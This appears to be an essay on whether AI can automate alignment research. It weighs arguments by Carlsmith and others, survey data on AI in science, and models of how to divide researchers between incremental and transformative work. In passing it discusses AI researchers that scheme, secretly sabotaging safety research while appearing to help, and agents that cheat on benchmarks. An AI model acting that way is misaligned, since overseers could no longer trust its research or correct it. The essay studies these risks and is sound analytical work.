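Nobody has measured how much transformative alignment research people could state as precisely as a mathematical conjecture. Mathematicians usually agree on what a famous conjecture means long before anyone proves it, but alignment researchers often disagree about what they are trying to prove. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) gives the example of a model's "persona", the character it seems to adopt. A theorist could define it as a pattern of behaviour that the model returns to after a disturbance, as a hidden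 variable, or as a cluster in the model's internal activity. AI could prove theorems about all three, but the proofs wouldn't settle which definition captures what developers are worried about.

Africa thinks most agendas on his team's list are stuck at this stage. Three out of five said outright that they hadn't found the right precise questions. This is only one team's impression, but it fits with how much theorists disagree about which problems are the core of alignment.

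A bad definition could be worse than none. If a company proved its system harmless under a definition that left out manipulation, the proof would be valid, but the system might still manipulate people. A high score on a poor benchmark misleads in the same way, but a proof sounds more final.

Easier proofs should also help somewhat with definitions. Theorists often reject a definition when they discover that it implies something absurd, which can take months. An AI that found such consequences overnight would let them discard bad definitions much faster. It wouldn't show them when to stop looking for a better definition, because a definition can survive every such test and still fail to capture the intended concept.

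### Carlsmith's argument

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" work, people watch a score. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they also have to interpret experiments and decide what to try next, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments, which humanity has a good record of doing. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where people have disagreed for a very long time.

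On this view, most current alignment research is normal science. The conceptual part includes proposing approaches that nobody can test yet, working out what could go wrong, and making an overall case that a system is safe. Carlsmith's distinction between conceptual and empirical work is different from the one between incremental and transformative work. Relativity was a major theoretical advance, but Carlsmith counts it as empirical because it made testable predictions. A successful theory of how training generalises to new situations could be both transformative and testable.

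Carlsmith wants the field to aim first for AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could also do the research. It is probably much easier, and the resulting AI would supply many fast researchers just when AI was speeding up everything else.

Carlsmith would automate the empirical work first. AI systems could then run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI in areas where people's own judgement is weak. They could test, for example, whether judges reach better conclusions after hearing two AIs debate, or whether a model trained to answer honestly when the answers are known stays honest when they aren't. Researchers would use whatever worked to automate conceptual research safely. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first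 stage can succeed without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test, though the full path to safe superintelligence probably requires some.

The plan could fail if the AI systems doing the research were scheming (secretly pursuing their own goals), because they could sabotage the research while appearing to help. It could also fail if companies put too little money, effort or time into it. Carlsmith calls these practical failures extremely serious and thinks the ability to slow AI development remains very important.

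### Errors that nobody would notice

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could end in catastrophe even if no AI is scheming. Its concern is with tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Two such tasks are central to deciding whether a new model is safe: judging how far test results from today's models apply to the next one, and combining many results that may share a hidden flaw.

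The second task can change the answer a lot. Suppose people initially think there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming. AI researchers then produce ten reassuring papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. If they all depend on one assumption, so that they would all have come out the same way, they count as a single paper and the chance is still 33 percent. The company could then be wrong to release the model even if each paper accurately reports what it found.

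Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those made by AI systems to be harder to find. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers catch but leaves the ones they miss. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose such errors. In alignment research, an over-optimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before that happens.

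Their list of hard-to-supervise tasks includes deciding which research directions deserve more effort. If the field asked AI how to divide alignment researchers, the advice would therefore be about as hard to check as a theory of agents.

The argument doesn't show how often such errors would happen or how large they would be, but it is a good reason not to infer from success on benchmarks that AI can be trusted with the rest.

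### Bottlenecks and the best split

Across the sciences, the hardest part of research already seems to be changing. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in September, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They used most of that time for more research, but experiments and validation became bottlenecks. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a lot of time spent checking AI's output.

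These are scientists' own estimates, and people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them. But the scientists' behaviour is consistent with the estimates. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists using ChatGPT followed up on its answers after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request needed greater expertise.

The scientists in the survey also reported a shift towards safer questions. If the same happens in alignment, AI will draw researchers even more strongly towards work with quick feedback, because the agendas where it helps most will produce even more visible results.

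Checking also limits how much AI can increase one person's output. Suppose an incremental project and a transformative one each take 40 hours. Choosing the question and checking the answer take 10 of those hours on the incremental project and 30 on the transformative one. If AI does everything else, a researcher can finish four times as many incremental projects, but the number of transformative projects rises by only a third.

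In Kitcher's model, this is like adding researchers to both agendas, but many more to the incremental one. The incremental agenda then approaches its ceiling with far fewer people, so the rest should move to the transformative one. In the original worked example, the best split changes from 59 incremental and 41 transformative researchers to about 33 and 67. If better definitions let AI do as much of the transformative work as of the incremental work, making people four times as productive on both, the best split would be about 52 incremental and 48 transformative.

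AI can also have the opposite effect and shift researchers toward incremental work. Suppose the ceilings are still 50 percent for incremental work and 20 percent for transformative work, but each person closes only 0.2 percent of the remaining gap on either agenda, and a transformative success is worth five times as much as an incremental one. With unlimited researchers, the transformative agenda would then be worth twice as much as the incremental one. Without AI, all 100 people should do transformative work. If AI lets each person do four times as much incremental work but only a third more transformative work, about 63 should do incremental work, because most of that work remains to be done. The field therefore has to know both whether AI is better at incremental research and whether that research is nearly finished, given that new models keep introducing new failures to fix.

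### Two opposite conclusions

Some people conclude that humans should concentrate on the work that is hardest to check, because AI will do the rest. Africa came close to this view in March 2026, when he advised funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out well-specified projects and to invest in researchers who are good at turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing directions.

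This depends on AI doing the rest. Chen's results are evidence that it can, for failures with good benchmarks. But people still choose the benchmarks, step in when agents get stuck and watch for cheating. Owen's early answer in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* is no. If the alignment field lost most of its experimenters now, it would probably have too few people to supervise the agents.

It also depends on people keeping their advantage long enough to use it. Africa expected no great change in AI's ability to formalise problems within 18 months, or until September 2027, but admitted the quantitative evidence was thin. The people who move must also be good at the new work. Africa's advice is about senior researchers with excellent judgement, so it gives a typical engineer little reason to become a theorist.

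Others draw the opposite conclusion from arguments like Carlsmith's, although Carlsmith doesn't recommend any particular balance. They think people should do the near-term work that makes AI systems trustworthy as researchers, and leave fundamental problems to those systems because they could work much faster. If AI could do every step 20 times faster, the theory of agents that needed four consecutive three-year steps would take about seven months, so starting it today would gain very little.

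That works only if the seven months are available. The same AI would be speeding up the development of more dangerous systems, so some company would have to delay those systems while its AI researchers finished the theory. People who don't expect any company to do this have a stronger reason to start now, though a 12-year project that starts now would probably also finish too late.

The plan also assumes that near-term work is enough to make the AIs doing the research trustworthy. The objection from Bowkis and colleagues is strongest against this assumption. They see two main ways to train AI for tasks that people can't judge well. One is to train it on easier tasks and understand generalisation well enough to predict what it will do on the harder ones. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check, but nobody has a satisfactory way to recombine the parts when their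 errors are related. Both contain unsolved theoretical problems, and people can't safely leave those problems to the AIs whose trustworthiness depends on the answers.

So the two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. A theory of generalisation is fundamental research that has to come before the handover, at least in a form good enough to rely on. A theory of how an ideal agent should make decisions can more plausibly wait, unless the handover turns out to need it. Someone choosing between transformative agendas could ask which ones are needed before the handover.

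Experiments could also test how safe it is to leave hard-to-check work to AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions whose answers experts can judge reliably but non-experts can't. Researchers could give non-experts an AI's answers and various tools for checking them, and count how many wrong answers they accept. Researchers could also ask AI to continue research projects that people finished after its training data ended, and compare its conclusions with the ones those people reached. The case for leaving fundamental work to AI would be stronger if non-experts with good tools caught nearly all the errors. If they regularly accepted wrong answers that the AI stated confidently, the field would need more people doing fundamental work now.
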